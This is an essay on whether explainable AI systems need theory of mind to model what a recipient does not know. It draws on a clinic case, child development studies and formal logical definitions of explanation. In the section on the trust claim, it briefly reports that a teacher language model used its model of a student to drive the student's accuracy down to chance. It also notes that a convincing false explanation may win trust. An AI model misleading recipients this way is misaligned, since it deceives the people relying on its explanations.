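# Theory of mind in explainable AI: whether an explainer must model what the recipient does not know

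## The claim and the concepts it uses

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is older than the current wave of machine learning. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could already show which of its hand-coded rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Modern systems learn their behaviour from data and often have no readable list of rules, so researchers have developed substitutes, such as methods that score how much each input contributed to an output. Most of this work concerns the AI system, but a smaller line of work concerns what an explanation has to do for the person receiving it, and what the explaining system would need to know about that person to do it.

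A 74-year-old woman with a painful knee asks her new doctor for ibuprofen. The clinic's AI system, which reads patient records and comments on prescriptions, advises against it. When the doctor, the patient and the engineer who maintains the system each ask why, the system gives them all the same answer, that her eGFR is 28.

The sentence is true, and it is enough for the doctor, who had not seen last week's blood test. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) measures how well the kidneys filter blood. A healthy young adult has a value of about 100, and doctors generally avoid ibuprofen when a patient's value is below 30 because the drug reduces blood flow to the kidneys. The patient learns nothing from the sentence because she has never heard of eGFR. The engineer learns nothing from it either, because the number was already on the engineer's screen, in the record that went into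 the system. The engineer wants to know whether that number affected the output or whether something else in the record did.

An *explainer* is the person or system that gives an explanation, and a *recipient* is the person or system that the explanation is for (many papers say "explainee"). In the clinic, the explainer treated the three recipients as if they were one.

To treat recipients differently, an explainer would need something like *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, ignorance and goals to others and use this to predict or help them. *Theory of Mind* (Wellman, 2024) describes the false-belief test, the standard test of whether children have this ability. A child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave, and then somebody moves the toy to a cupboard. Younger children expect Jill to look in the cupboard, where the toy is, while older ones expect her to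 look in the drawer, where she thinks it is.

The *recipient model* is the explainer's representation of what the recipient knows, believes and can infer. It can be as simple as a record of what the explainer has already said, which Miller (2018) counts as a simple model of the other party in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation. Miller also describes a program with a fairly detailed recipient model, EDGE, which Alison Cawsey built in the early 1990s to explain complex principles in dialogue. EDGE tracked what the user knew about the topic and the user's general level of expertise. It asked direct questions ("Do you know X?"), treated requests for clarification as evidence, and inferred the rest.

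A *second-order model* is the explainer's representation of what the recipient believes about the explainer. Suppose the patient thinks her insurer runs the system to save money on drugs. She may then hear any sentence about her kidneys as an excuse, even one well suited to what she knows about them. Miller reports experimental evidence for this concern from Dodd and Bradshaw. Participants judged the causes of a car accident from an account that came from either a neutral bystander or the driver. They later remembered false presuppositions in the account as facts if it came from the bystander, but not if it came from the driver.

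### Four kinds of knowledge gap

A *knowledge gap* is something the recipient lacks and needs for the purpose at hand. The patient does not know how her blood pressure tablets act on the vessels in her kidneys, but that is not a gap if she only has to pick another painkiller. Even with this restriction, people in the clinic can have quite different gaps.

- *A missing fact.* The doctor has not seen the blood test and has no opinion about this patient's kidneys. One number is enough.
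- *A false belief.* The patient believes that a medicine she can buy without a prescription cannot do serious harm. More facts about kidneys may leave that belief standing. The explainer has to contradict it.
- *A missing concept.* The patient has no idea of a filtration rate, so the number 28 has nothing to attach to. She first needs something like "your kidneys clean your blood, and yours now do it at less than a third of the speed of a healthy young person's".
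- *A missing inference.* The doctor knows that the patient takes ramipril, a blood pressure drug that widens the vessel leading out of each filter in the kidney. The doctor also knows that ibuprofen narrows the vessel leading in. What the doctor has not done is put the two together and conclude that the pressure inside the filter will drop from both ends. No new fact is necessary here, only a nudge.

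The same sentence can fill different kinds of gap. If the doctor had remembered a normal kidney test from two years ago, she would have had to give up a belief to accept "her eGFR is 28", and might reasonably have suspected a laboratory error first. An explainer who modeled only that the doctor had not seen the test would not be ready for that response.

Developmental psychology gives some reason to distinguish ignorance from false belief. Wellman summarizes evidence that preschool children understand that someone can be ignorant of a thing before they understand that someone can believe something false about it. Monkeys and apes understand what others know and do not know, but it remains doubtful whether they understand false beliefs. An explainer could therefore spot ignorance well but false beliefs poorly, or the reverse, so a test of one skill is weak evidence about the other. Missing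 inferences pose another problem, because the explainer has to estimate what the recipient has worked out alone. Miller makes this point with a hypothetical explaining program, which must record what it has told the user and may also have to infer what the user has inferred.

### The claim and its three parts

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) state the claim compactly in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, in which they had one language model write explanations for another. They define teaching as providing needed information in a way that others understand, and note that people often consider it an important property of explainable AI. They write that when AI models teach through meaningful explanations, this "fosters transparency, warranted trust, and the ability for humans to make informed decisions". Explanations work partly by being informative and partly by filling specific gaps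 in the recipient's knowledge. On their account, an explainer can do this because it has theory of mind, understands what the recipient does not know, and can fit the explanation to the recipient's needs.

Saha and colleagues cite Miller's survey for the link between teaching and explainable AI. They cite a 2004 article by Henry Wellman and Kristin Lagattuta, on theory of mind in learning and teaching, for the idea that explanations fill gaps and that the explainer must know what the recipient lacks. For the related idea that a teacher who does not understand a student's needs cannot personalize an explanation, they cite *Theory of Mind* by Carlson, Koenig and Harms (2013). That work reviews when and how children come to understand minds, and its discussion of learning is about how this understanding informs the children's own learning. This is theory of mind in the recipient, which is not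 obviously evidence about explainers. Saha and colleagues give no citation for the sentence about transparency and warranted trust.

Versions of the claim keep appearing. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) follows Miller in holding that a good explanation must be relevant to both the question and the recipient's mental model, and concludes that theory of mind is required. *The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) criticizes most methods for producing the same explanation regardless of what the recipient knows, and proposes a formal structure for representing several observers' perspectives at once.

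The claim runs together three things that can be true or false separately:

1. **The gap claim:** explanations work by filling gaps in the recipient's knowledge.
2. **The modelling claim:** to fill those gaps, the explainer must represent them.
3. **The trust claim:** explaining in this way yields transparency and warranted trust.

*Warranted trust* here means trust that results from the system's actual trustworthiness and would fall if the system became less trustworthy. A patient who trusts the system because it sounds kind does not have warranted trust, even if the system is trustworthy.

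The gap claim can be true even if the modelling claim is false. Suppose the clinic's software prints the same text under every kidney warning, giving the test value, a plain-language explanation of it, and the threshold for the drug. The doctor reads the value and the patient reads the explanation. Both gaps close, although the software represents neither person. One may reply that the template's designer had already represented them by writing with typical doctors and patients in mind. I think that is true of most templates, but it reduces the modelling claim to the idea that somebody once had a rough sense of the audience. The version worth testing is the stronger claim that the explainer must represent what this particular recipient lacks.

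Learners can also close gaps without an explainer. Wellman (2016), in *Social Cognition and Education*, describes an experiment he ran with Jennifer Amsterlaw on three-year-olds who consistently failed false-belief tests. Over twelve sessions, the children predicted where a character would look for something and then saw where the character went. One group also had to say why the character went there, and nobody told them whether their explanations were right. That group went from 12% right answers to 75%, while a group that got the same number of problems without being asked to explain learned no more than children who had no training. Wellman stresses that the children produced the explanations themselves rather than simply receiving them. The modelling claim concerns explanations that one party gives to another, so this result does not refute it, but findings about "explanation and learning"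 from this tradition do not automatically support it either.

The trust claim can fail even if the other two hold. A system that knows exactly what the patient lacks is also well placed to mislead her. Miller observes that if the goal is to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve the explainer better than the true cause. Saha and colleagues found that a teacher model could use its representation of a student model to lower the student's accuracy to chance. Trust can also be warranted without explanations that fill gaps in the recipient's knowledge. The engineer might trust the system after comparing its warnings with patient outcomes for two years, and stop trusting it when the error rate rises.

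### Explaining the medicine and explaining the system

In the clinic, "Why?" can mean two things. The patient wants to know why ibuprofen is risky for her, and a pharmacist who had never heard of the AI system could explain the risk to her kidneys. The engineer wants to know why the system gave this output, which pharmacology alone can't explain. The doctor may want to know both.

The answers can differ. Suppose the system had learned from old prescriptions that doctors rarely give ibuprofen to people over 70, and the patient's age alone triggered the warning. "Her eGFR is 28" would still be true and an excellent reason to avoid the drug, and the doctor would still learn something about the patient. But it would be a wrong account of what produced the system's output. How accurately an explanation gives that account is usually called its *fidelity*, and here it would be low. Miller similarly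 distinguishes a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an explanation of the actual decision-making process.

Real conversations move from one to the other. In Miller's example, a user asks an imaginary image classifier why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the program points to the eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Within a few exchanges, the topic has moved from the animal to the program's training and then to its purpose.

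This affects how much the evidence can show. Saha and colleagues introduce their work by discussing transparency and trust, but they measure whether the student model answers more questions correctly, which concerns the subject being taught. They distinguish this aim from testing whether a student can predict the teacher's own answers, which researchers use to measure whether explanations are faithful to the teacher. They also acknowledge that a model's predictions may not be faithful to the reasoning steps it writes down. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in robotics in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, where they observe that existing applications of theory of mind rarely assess whether explanations correspond to the robot's internal reasoning. They propose building theory of mind into explainable AI, which they think focuses too much on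 the system and too little on the user.

A good model of the recipient would help with both questions, since the engineer also has gaps in their knowledge. But it could only help the explainer choose which truths about the system to tell. To find those truths, the explainer needs access to whatever produced the output, which even perfect knowledge of the engineer's mind would not provide.

Conceptual arguments, formal models and experiments with human explainers are relevant mainly to the gap claim and the modelling claim. Experiments with language models also test whether representing the recipient improves what the recipient can then do. Testing the trust claim requires studies of people who receive explanations from AI systems that are sometimes wrong, because only these studies can show whether trust rises and falls with the quality of the advice.

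## Arguments that an explanation depends on what the recipient lacks

The argument for modelling the recipient is older than most of explainable AI. Philosophers and psychologists worked out its parts separately, mostly between the 1960s and the 1990s, and usually with no machine in view. Put together, the parts make an argument in five steps:

1. An explanation answers a question that somebody has.
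2. Somebody has that question because they lack something they would need to answer it.
3. What counts as an answer depends on the alternatives the asker has in mind and on the context.
4. So a good explanation supplies what the recipient lacks and leaves out what the recipient already has. In short, it fits the gap.
5. So the explainer must represent the gap.

Steps 1 to 4 state the gap claim. Step 5 is the modelling claim, which people who accept the first four steps often treat as a formality. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) argue in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* that the explainer must tailor an explanation to its recipient, because an explanation that serves one agent may not serve another. They add that much earlier work in the social sciences and AI treats theory of mind as central to explaining things to others.

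### From a question to a gap

Sylvain Bromberger, a philosopher who wrote about why-questions in the 1960s, described the asker as someone in a predicament. In what he called a *p-predicament*, a person believes that a question has a right answer but can think of no answer that survives their own objections. In a *b-predicament*, the question has a right answer that the person could not come up with. Suppose the doctor in the clinic has not seen the blood test, and she considers a stomach ulcer, an allergy and a blood thinner but rules them all out. She is in a p-predicament. The patient is in a b-predicament, because the right answer involves a filtration rate, which she does not know exists.

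Bromberger's analysis already included the explainer's beliefs. On this analysis, when a tutor explains something to a tutee, the tutor knows, believes or at least assumes that the tutee is in a predicament of this sort. A lecturer can meet this condition just by assuming that nobody in the hall knows the answer, without thinking about any particular listener.

Some explanations don't answer a question that anyone has asked. A student in an oral exam explains photosynthesis to an examiner who already understands it, though the examiner does lack knowledge about the student. The clinic's warning appears on the screen before anyone has asked for it. One can repair step 1 by saying that an explanation answers a question the recipient has or would have.

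False beliefs are harder to accommodate. The patient who thinks non-prescription medicines are harmless has no question and is in no predicament, because she sees nothing that needs explaining. She still has a gap in her knowledge, which an explainer who waits for questions may never discover.

Even when somebody does ask why, the words may not settle what would answer them. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), analysed a why-question as a combination of three things: a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (the topic together with the alternatives to it) and a relevance relation (the respect in which the asker wants a reason). An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Here P is the topic, X is the contrast class, and A is a true statement that bears the relevance relation to both. The context fixes X and the relevance relation. When the patient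 says "Why can't I have ibuprofen?", she could be asking at least three questions:

- *Why ibuprofen, when paracetamol is fine?* Because paracetamol at normal doses has much less effect on the blood vessels of the kidneys.
- *Why me, when my husband takes it?* Because your kidneys filter blood much more slowly than his do.
- *Why now, when I took it two years ago?* Because your kidneys have become worse since then.

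Each answer is true, but it would not address the other questions. Miller lists among the survey's main findings that people ask why something happened instead of something else, not simply why it happened.

But contrast gives only modest support to the idea that explainers need theory of mind, because the system could ask the patient which question she means. She usually knows, even if she has not said it. Later logical models, by Peter Gärdenfors and by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, tie explanation more closely to what a particular person believes.

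The rule against telling people what they already know comes from the study of conversation. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, proposed in lectures in 1967 that listeners expect speakers to follow maxims such as being relevant and giving as much information as the exchange requires but no more. The psychologist Denis Hilton applied this to causal explanation around 1990. Hilton argued that because one person explains something to another, the explainer must decide which causes to mention as well as find them. The patient's risk depends on her low filtration rate, the ramipril, the way ibuprofen acts on blood vessels, and the fact that kidneys need blood, but hardly anyone would mention the need for blood.

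Breaking the maxims can mislead the listener as well as bore her. If the doctor read the blood test ten minutes ago and the system tells her that the eGFR is 28, she may conclude that it has no other evidence, because she assumes that the explainer chose its words with her in mind.

Miller combines these ideas in a description of how people explain everyday events to one another. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and a statistical generalization does not satisfy them unless it comes with a cause. They present the explanation "relative to the explainer's beliefs about the explainee's beliefs". This description makes steps 1 to 4 plausible for a system that has to explain things to people, but it does not establish that an explainer without such beliefs would fail. Miller also notes that cognitive biases influence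 which causes people select, so a designer may not want to copy the human practice entirely.

### What teaching presupposes

Developmental psychology supports step 5 more directly. Wellman and Lagattuta's 2004 article, which Saha and colleagues cite for the claim, connects explanation with teaching. A teacher tries to change what someone else knows, and trying to do that requires seeing the other person as lacking something. The same is true of explaining.

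This is convincing as a point about intentions. Sobel et al. (2007) describe an experiment in which children heard about a teacher who wrongly thought that a pupil already knew a song. Three-year-olds went by the pupil's actual ignorance and expected the teacher to teach the song, while five-year-olds said that the teacher would not. The older children understood that the decision to teach depends on whether the teacher believes the pupil lacks knowledge, even if that belief is wrong. But a teacher who has decided to teach may need to know much more, or perhaps no more, to teach well.

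Children start teaching before they can reliably pass a false-belief test. Studies cited by Bass, Gopnik and colleagues in *Children's developing theory of mind and pedagogical evidence selection* report that 12-month-olds selectively point things out to adults who do not know about them, and that three-year-olds teach other children without prompting. Corriveau, Cui and Ronfard (2017) report that three-year-olds also understand that teaching is for learners who lack knowledge. This fits the evidence in *Social Cognition and Education* that children usually understand ignorance before false belief. Recognizing that somebody does not know something seems to be enough for children to start teaching.

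Bass and colleagues tested what a richer model of the recipient adds. They showed children a toy that lit up only when somebody put a red block on it, whatever the block's shape. An adult who had seen a red square work then announced that square blocks made the toy go. The child put a red square and a red circle on the toy together, and both sides of the toy lit up. The adult asked the child to point and explain why that happened. The red square fit the adult's belief, but the red circle contradicted it. For other children, the adult mistakenly believed that circles made the toy go, so the square was the useful block. Four-year-olds reliably chose the block that contradicted the adult's belief and gave causal explanations, but three-year-olds did not.

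In a second experiment, Bass and colleagues found that children with better theory of mind were more likely to choose the right evidence, even after controlling for age and understanding of number conservation (knowing that spreading out a row of objects does not change how many there are). They think a teacher in this situation must infer that the learner's belief is false, that the learner thinks it is true, and that a particular piece of evidence would contradict it. They contrast this with merely correcting what the learner does. A teacher who says "use this one" and hands over a red square gets the toy to light up, but the learner may still believe that squares make it light up.

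This is good evidence that representing a false belief helps an explainer correct it. It is weaker evidence about how explainers find out what others believe. The adult stated the false belief aloud, and the experimenter made sure the child could repeat it, so the children had to use a recipient model but did not have to build one. *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality* (2026) reports that, in a less controlled setting, children with higher theory-of-mind scores used more cognitive teaching strategies with their siblings. This is consistent with the first finding but does not isolate the cause.

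### Explanations without a hearer

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated mid-20th-century philosophy of science, would have objected to step 1. For Hempel, a scientific explanation is an argument whose premises include at least one law of nature and some statements about particular conditions. The event to be explained follows from these premises, either with certainty or with high probability. Hempel knew that in ordinary life people explain things *to* somebody, but he deliberately set this aside. He compared explanation with mathematical proof, because whether something is a proof does not depend on who reads it.

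David Lewis took a similar position in 1986. He held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which is the same whoever asks. He acknowledged that an explanation can still disappoint the recipient. The recipient may already know the information or want a different kind. The explanation may also be hard to take in, or leave the recipient's existing false belief uncorrected. These problems overlap a good deal with the kinds of knowledge gap in the clinic. But Lewis thought they could spoil a conversation about anything, so he saw no special need for a theory of explanation to account for them.

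For someone building an explaining system, the disagreement is partly about where to draw the line between explanation and conversation. The system has to deliver explanations, and it can commit every fault on Lewis's list by misjudging the recipient. Those faults are equally harmful to the patient whether or not they are called "conversational".

Still, if everything about an explanation depended on the asker, a strange enough question could turn anything into an explanation. Hempel's and Lewis's accounts protect against this, but the five steps might not. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon pressed this objection against van Fraassen in 1987. Suppose somebody asks why John F. Kennedy died on the date he did, with astrological influence in mind as the relevance relation. On van Fraassen's account, it seems, a true statement about the positions of the planets could then explain the date. To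 rule this out, an account of explanation needs some constraint besides the asker's interests.

The engineer in the clinic needs the same protection, because fitting an explanation to the engineer's beliefs does not change what produced the warning. Step 1 should therefore say that the recipient's question selects among the facts but does not create them. This change does not affect the rest of the argument.

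### Gaps that take shape in dialogue

Other critics think the five steps are not social enough, because they treat the gap as fully formed before anyone speaks, so that the explainer only has to detect it. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) describes a framework by Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues in which the explainer and the recipient work out together what the gap is and construct the understanding together. The recipient gives cues that steer the explanation. The explainer monitors these cues and offers temporary support at the right moment, which psychologists call scaffolding.

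Suppose the patient asks whether ibuprofen would upset her stomach, and the doctor says that the worry is her kidneys. She then asks what is wrong with her kidneys, and the conversation moves on from painkillers. The doctor's answer created a new gap in her understanding. She did not arrive with the question about her kidneys because she did not know there was anything to ask about, and the doctor could not have discovered it in her mind at the start.

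Rohlfing and colleagues raise a serious objection to any system that profiles the recipient once and then writes a single explanation. Their objection does not support doing without recipient models, because monitoring someone's understanding means keeping an estimate of it. If anything, they require more of the explainer than the original argument did, since the recipient model must change from one reply to the next.

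Moll (2020) similarly argues that existing theories of teaching and testimony do not explain why children are such avid learners, even though children learn most of what they know from others. A theory that begins with an explainer noticing what the recipient lacks does little to explain why the recipient would want to learn it.

Keenan and Sokol go further than Rohlfing and colleagues. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that information cannot pass directly from one system to another. Each system, whether a mind or a social system such as law, produces its own information from what it observes. Communication then has three parts. An explainer selects some information and gives it a form, such as a chart or a sentence, which Luhmann called the *utterance*. An observer then understands or misunderstands by distinguishing the information from the form. When the screen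 shows "eGFR 28", the doctor produces her own information from what she sees, and the result depends heavily on the medical protocols she works under.

Keenan and Sokol reject the picture of explanations as "filling gaps", which relies on much the same image of the mind that preschool children may have. Sobel et al. recount Sidney Strauss and Tamar Shilony's suggestion that these children may think of the mind as a container that passively acquires ideas.

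The claim that an explanation depends on what the recipient lacks does not require treating explanation as a transfer. An explanation works if the recipient, after observing it, can understand or do something they could not before. Keenan and Sokol agree that the explainer has to select what will count as pertinent information for the recipient. Making that selection seems to require some expectations about the recipient.

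Their account is more useful on where those expectations can come from. The designers can set the selection criteria in advance, the recipient can select through an interface, or the two can share the work. Designers can also study the recipient's role instead of the recipient's mind. Suppose the clinic's rules require a doctor who overrides a warning to record the test value and a reason. A system that supplies the value and the usual reasons serves her well without representing her individual beliefs.

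Keenan and Sokol also hold that an explaining system can only simulate communication, partly because it cannot change its mind or adapt creatively to people. This describes the explanation tools they had in mind better than today's conversational systems, which do revise an answer when a user objects. It is unclear whether such revision counts as understanding in Luhmann's sense, but the patient may not need that kind of understanding from the system.

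### Whether an explainer can fit a gap without representing it

Somebody who accepts steps 1 to 4 can still reject step 5. An explanation can fit its recipient without the explainer modelling what the recipient does not know, just as a shoe shop does not need to know a customer's size if it stocks every size and lets people try the shoes on.

Step 5 is trivially true if any successful explanation counts as proof that the explainer represented the gap. A more useful test for representation requires that something in the explainer varies with what this recipient lacks, and that the explainer uses it to choose what to say. At least three familiar ways of explaining might work without passing that test.

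Someone who writes a pharmacology textbook explains kidney damage to thousands of people without meeting them. The psychologist Jerome Bruner would have said that this writer still has a model of the recipient. His *Folk Pedagogy* describes teaching as "inevitably based on notions about the nature of the learner's mind". The writer assumes that readers know what blood pressure is but not what a filtration rate is, and may add a box on the common belief that non-prescription drugs are harmless. So the textbook, like the fixed text under the clinic's kidney warnings, reflects an implicit model of a typical reader and doesn't adapt to individual readers.

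Textbooks work without modeling each reader, in part because readers can skip what they know and look up what they don't. A speaker cannot count on this, since a listener has no good way to skip ahead. The case for modeling the individual recipient is therefore stronger for a spoken explanation or a two-line warning than for a long document with an index.

The clinic's screen could offer the patient a menu of questions, such as "What is eGFR?", "What can I take instead?" and "What information did the system use?" Keenan and Sokol describe something similar, in which recipients can customize counterfactual explanations within a fixed protocol. These explanations state how the outcome would have differed if some detail had been different. The designer still has to guess what people might ask, but the patient knows that she doesn't know what eGFR is and can choose that question herself.

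A menu of questions works only as far as people know what they lack. In 2004, Candice Mills and Frank Keil asked children how well they understood how things like toasters work. The children overestimated their understanding, and the youngest gave themselves the highest ratings. Adults in the clinic may have a similar problem. A patient who is sure that ibuprofen is harmless has no reason to press "Can this drug hurt me?" A doctor who has not connected ramipril with ibuprofen might not open a page on interactions unless she half suspects one. A menu can work well for missing facts, and for missing concepts if the recipient notices the unfamiliar word. For false beliefs and missing inferences, the designer has to anticipate them and put the answer where people will see it without asking.

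The system could also give a short explanation and let the recipient ask follow-up questions until satisfied. If each question revealed what was still missing, the explainer might not need a detailed model of what the recipient knows. A thermostat works in roughly this way, keeping a room warm by reacting to the temperature without representing the windows or the weather. Human tutors lend this idea some support, since they often do without a detailed model of the student.

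But replies are harder to interpret than a thermometer reading. Suppose the patient says, "But I buy it at the supermarket." She hasn't asked a question, so to answer her well, the explainer has to infer that she believes supermarket medicines are safe. The loop was supposed to make attributing beliefs unnecessary. The explainer also has to remember the conversation, or it may define eGFR again. Miller counts even a record of what the explainer has said as a simple recipient model, so a loop with a memory includes a recipient model.

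A loop can also stop too early, since the patient may misunderstand, say "I see, thank you" and leave. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, a review, reports that three-year-olds tend to treat having taught another child a game as evidence that the child learned it. Four- and five-year-olds pay more attention to how the learner plays, and can infer from mistakes what the learner knows. Software that marks a warning as "explained" once the text has been on the screen likewise treats giving an explanation as evidence that it was understood. To do better, it would have to look for signs of misunderstanding that the patient does not report, and have some idea what they mean.

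All of these methods rely on some model of recipients. The textbook and the menu depend on somebody's general idea of the audience, and the loop gradually builds a limited model of the individual. But the methods do count against the strong reading of step 5, which requires the explainer to work out in detail, and in advance, what this particular person believes. A weaker version, which requires the explainer to represent a gap to the extent that the recipient cannot or will not reveal it, is more defensible. By that standard, the explainer needs to model little about a doctor who asks for a test result, but much more about a patient who has a false belief and asks no questions.

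### What recipients fill in for themselves

Gaps can also stay hidden because recipients fill them with guesses. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) examines how this happens with explanations of AI behaviour, drawing on research into how people explain one another's actions. People look for the actor's view of the world, what shaped it, and causes that affected the outcome without affecting that view.

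Their example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris covered the camera, so the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and the car drove at 50. It then hit a bump that nobody could have seen and left the road. The sign, the camera and the debris all contributed to the misreading, while the bump contributed only to the crash.

If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, the recipient may fill it in incorrectly. Someone told only that the car was driving at 50 in a 20 zone could suppose that the software ignores speed limits, when it was keeping to the limit it had read. People commonly understand machines by analogy with humans, and they can draw many such guesses from that analogy. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed a wide variety of explanation methods and found that each left out at least one part.

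Children also seem to draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Corriveau and colleagues describe a study in which some children were taught what a new toy could do. When left to play freely, they concentrated on what they had been taught, while children without a lesson explored what else the toy could do. A natural reading is that the taught children assumed the teacher would have shown them anything else interesting the toy did.

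As remedies, Jacovi and colleagues propose giving recipients a complete causal story and letting them explore contrasts, such as "What if the camera had been clean?" Neither remedy obviously requires a model of the individual. The complete story has the same parts for everyone because it is based on what people in general look for when they try to understand behaviour. However, it conflicts with Grice's advice, since many recipients will already know some of the parts. To be brief, an explainer has to judge which missing parts a particular recipient will fill in correctly. The need for that judgment may be a better reason to model the individual recipient than the original five steps, though Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss it in these terms.

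Giving recipients the fact they lack would not guarantee an accurate picture of the system, and neither does meeting Jacovi and colleagues' definition of success. They call an explanation successful if it leaves the recipient with a coherent mental model, one that further observations of the AI do not contradict. They treat fidelity as useful but not necessary, partly because completely faithful explanations that people can read are probably out of reach. Suppose again that the patient's age alone triggered the ibuprofen warning. The doctor reads "her eGFR is 28" and concludes that the system checks kidney function. As long as all her patients over 70 have weak kidneys, nothing contradicts that conclusion. If a healthy 75-year-old then gets the same warning, she has a reason to ask what triggers it. If no such patient comes in, she keeps a coherent but false belief about the system, even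 though the explanation gave her the fact she was missing about the patient.

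## Logical models of explanation as a change in the recipient's beliefs

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (1980), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued that an explanation must be judged relative to a person's state of knowledge, and that it must make the explained fact more credible in that state. However, someone who asks why something happened is already sure that it happened, so nothing can make the fact more credible to them. A later version of his definition removes this difficulty by judging the explanation against a state in which the person had not yet accepted the fact. Chajewska and Halpern examine that version critically in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997).

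Call the puzzling fact E, and let P stand for the person's probabilities. Take E out of the things the person is sure of, disturbing their other beliefs as little as possible, and call the resulting probabilities P⁻. Logicians call this step *contraction*. A statement X then explains E to this person if two conditions hold:

- P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E). Learning X would have made E more likely.
- P(X) < 1. The person does not already know X.

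In Gärdenfors's example, a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows nothing about him or about asbestos needs two statements to explain this: that he worked in asbestos manufacturing for many years, and that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer (the example's figure). A close friend already knows his job and needs only the statistic. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about Johansson needs only to be told about his job.

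Raising a probability is too weak a test for an explanation, however. A symptom makes a disease more likely, but nobody would accept "he has the symptom" as the reason why he has the disease. Chajewska and Halpern also point out that, by Gärdenfors's definition, "Johansson has lung cancer and this coin landed heads" is as powerful an explanation of the cancer as there can be. It makes the cancer certain, and nobody who hasn't seen the coin already knows the whole statement.

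### Explanations as causes the recipient does not know about

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) required an explanation to be a cause. In their basic definition, the recipient knows a *causal model* M, a set of variables with equations that describe how they depend on one another. The recipient may be unsure of the *context* u, the background circumstances from which the equations determine everything else. K is the set of contexts the recipient considers possible.

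Let φ be the fact to explain, and let X = x state that one or more variables have particular values. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the situation on its left. X = x explains φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: (M, u) ⊨ φ for every u in K. The recipient already accepts φ.
- EX2: X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) for every u in K where (M, u) ⊨ X = x. If the proposed explanation is true, it brought φ about.
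- EX3: No smaller part of X = x meets EX2. The explanation contains nothing idle.
- EX4: (M, u) ⊨ ¬(X = x) for some u in K, and (M, u′) ⊨ X = x for some u′ in K. The recipient does not yet know whether the proposed explanation is true.

A sufficient cause is, roughly, something without which φ would not have happened, once one has switched off any backup causes.

Suppose the clinic's system warns against ibuprofen if a patient has an eGFR below 30 or takes a blood thinner, and the doctor knows this rule. She sees a warning but has not looked at the blood test or the list of medicines, so she considers three contexts possible: weak kidneys, a blood thinner, or both. "The eGFR is below 30" is true in two of these and causes the warning in both, so it meets all four conditions. If she then opens the record and finds a low eGFR and no blood thinner, only one context remains. The low eGFR still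 caused the warning, but no statement can now meet EX4 because she already knows why the warning appeared.

EX4 is a formal version of the gap claim. Under it, explanations can differ between recipients, although causes are the same for everyone. For example, oxygen is not part of the explanation of a forest fire if the recipient already knows that there was oxygen.

The definition handles missing facts well but has trouble with the other kinds of gap. EX4 requires the recipient to think that the explanation might be true. A patient who is certain that her kidneys are healthy rules out every context with a low eGFR, so her eGFR cannot explain anything to her. The definition cannot represent missing inferences at all, because it treats a doctor who knows the equations and the context as knowing everything that follows from them, even if she has not made the connection between ramipril and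 ibuprofen.

The engineer knows the test value but not the rule. For such cases Halpern and Pearl give a more general definition, in which an explanation is a pair consisting of some causal information and a fact. But they apply EX4 only to the fact. Read literally, this excludes the engineer, who already knows the fact, although their discussion of Mr. Johansson suggests they wanted to include such people. Requiring the pair as a whole to be new to the recipient would seem to fix this.

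Both definitions state what would explain something to a person in a given state of knowledge, but they don't specify an explainer or how it would work that out. Chajewska and Halpern wanted systems that explain their findings to users, but for simplicity they assumed that the user knows exactly what the system knows, and left modelling the user for later. So one can make the gap claim exact without taking a position on the modelling claim.

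### An explainer with beliefs about the recipient

Shvo and colleagues add the explainer to the model. They begin with six requirements. An account of explanation should cover several agents, whether their beliefs are stored in a brain, a neural network or a database. It should allow those beliefs to be false or incomplete, and let the explainer reason about the recipient's beliefs. It should cover how recipients revise their beliefs when they hear something that contradicts them. Finally, explanations should be able to mention beliefs, as when someone says they didn't tell you where the party was because they thought you knew.

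Their definition needs two pieces of notation. B_i β means that agent i believes β, and [α]_i β means that β is true after agent i has revised their beliefs to take in α. Then α explains β to agent i if

[α]_i (B_i β ∧ ¬B_i ⊥),

where ⊥ is a contradiction. In words, after taking in α, the agent believes β and does not believe a contradiction. Older logical definitions added α to what the agent already believed and required the sum to be consistent. That ruled out any explanation that contradicts the recipient. Revision lets the recipient give something up, so the patient who is sure of her kidneys can now receive an explanation.

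Shvo and colleagues illustrate this with three housemates. Mary and Bob have found a hole in the roof. It rains overnight and the floor gets wet. Bob sleeps in a windowless room and does not notice the rain. Tom notices the rain, but he is just back from a trip and has not heard about the hole. All three know that rain and a hole together make a wet floor. Mary tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom that there is a hole. To choose these explanations, she needs beliefs about what each of them believes and what each will conclude from what she says.

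The definition can count an irrelevant statement as an explanation. Suppose Bob has already stepped in the puddle. If Mary tells him that it is Tuesday, he still believes that the floor is wet and his beliefs remain consistent, so by the definition she has explained the wet floor. The formal version of the story avoids this problem only because Mary thinks that Bob thinks the floor is dry. Her explanation then convinces him *that* the floor is wet, which is not the same as telling him *why*. It would help to first set aside Bob's belief that the floor is wet, using Gärdenfors's contraction, and then check whether Mary's statement would restore it.

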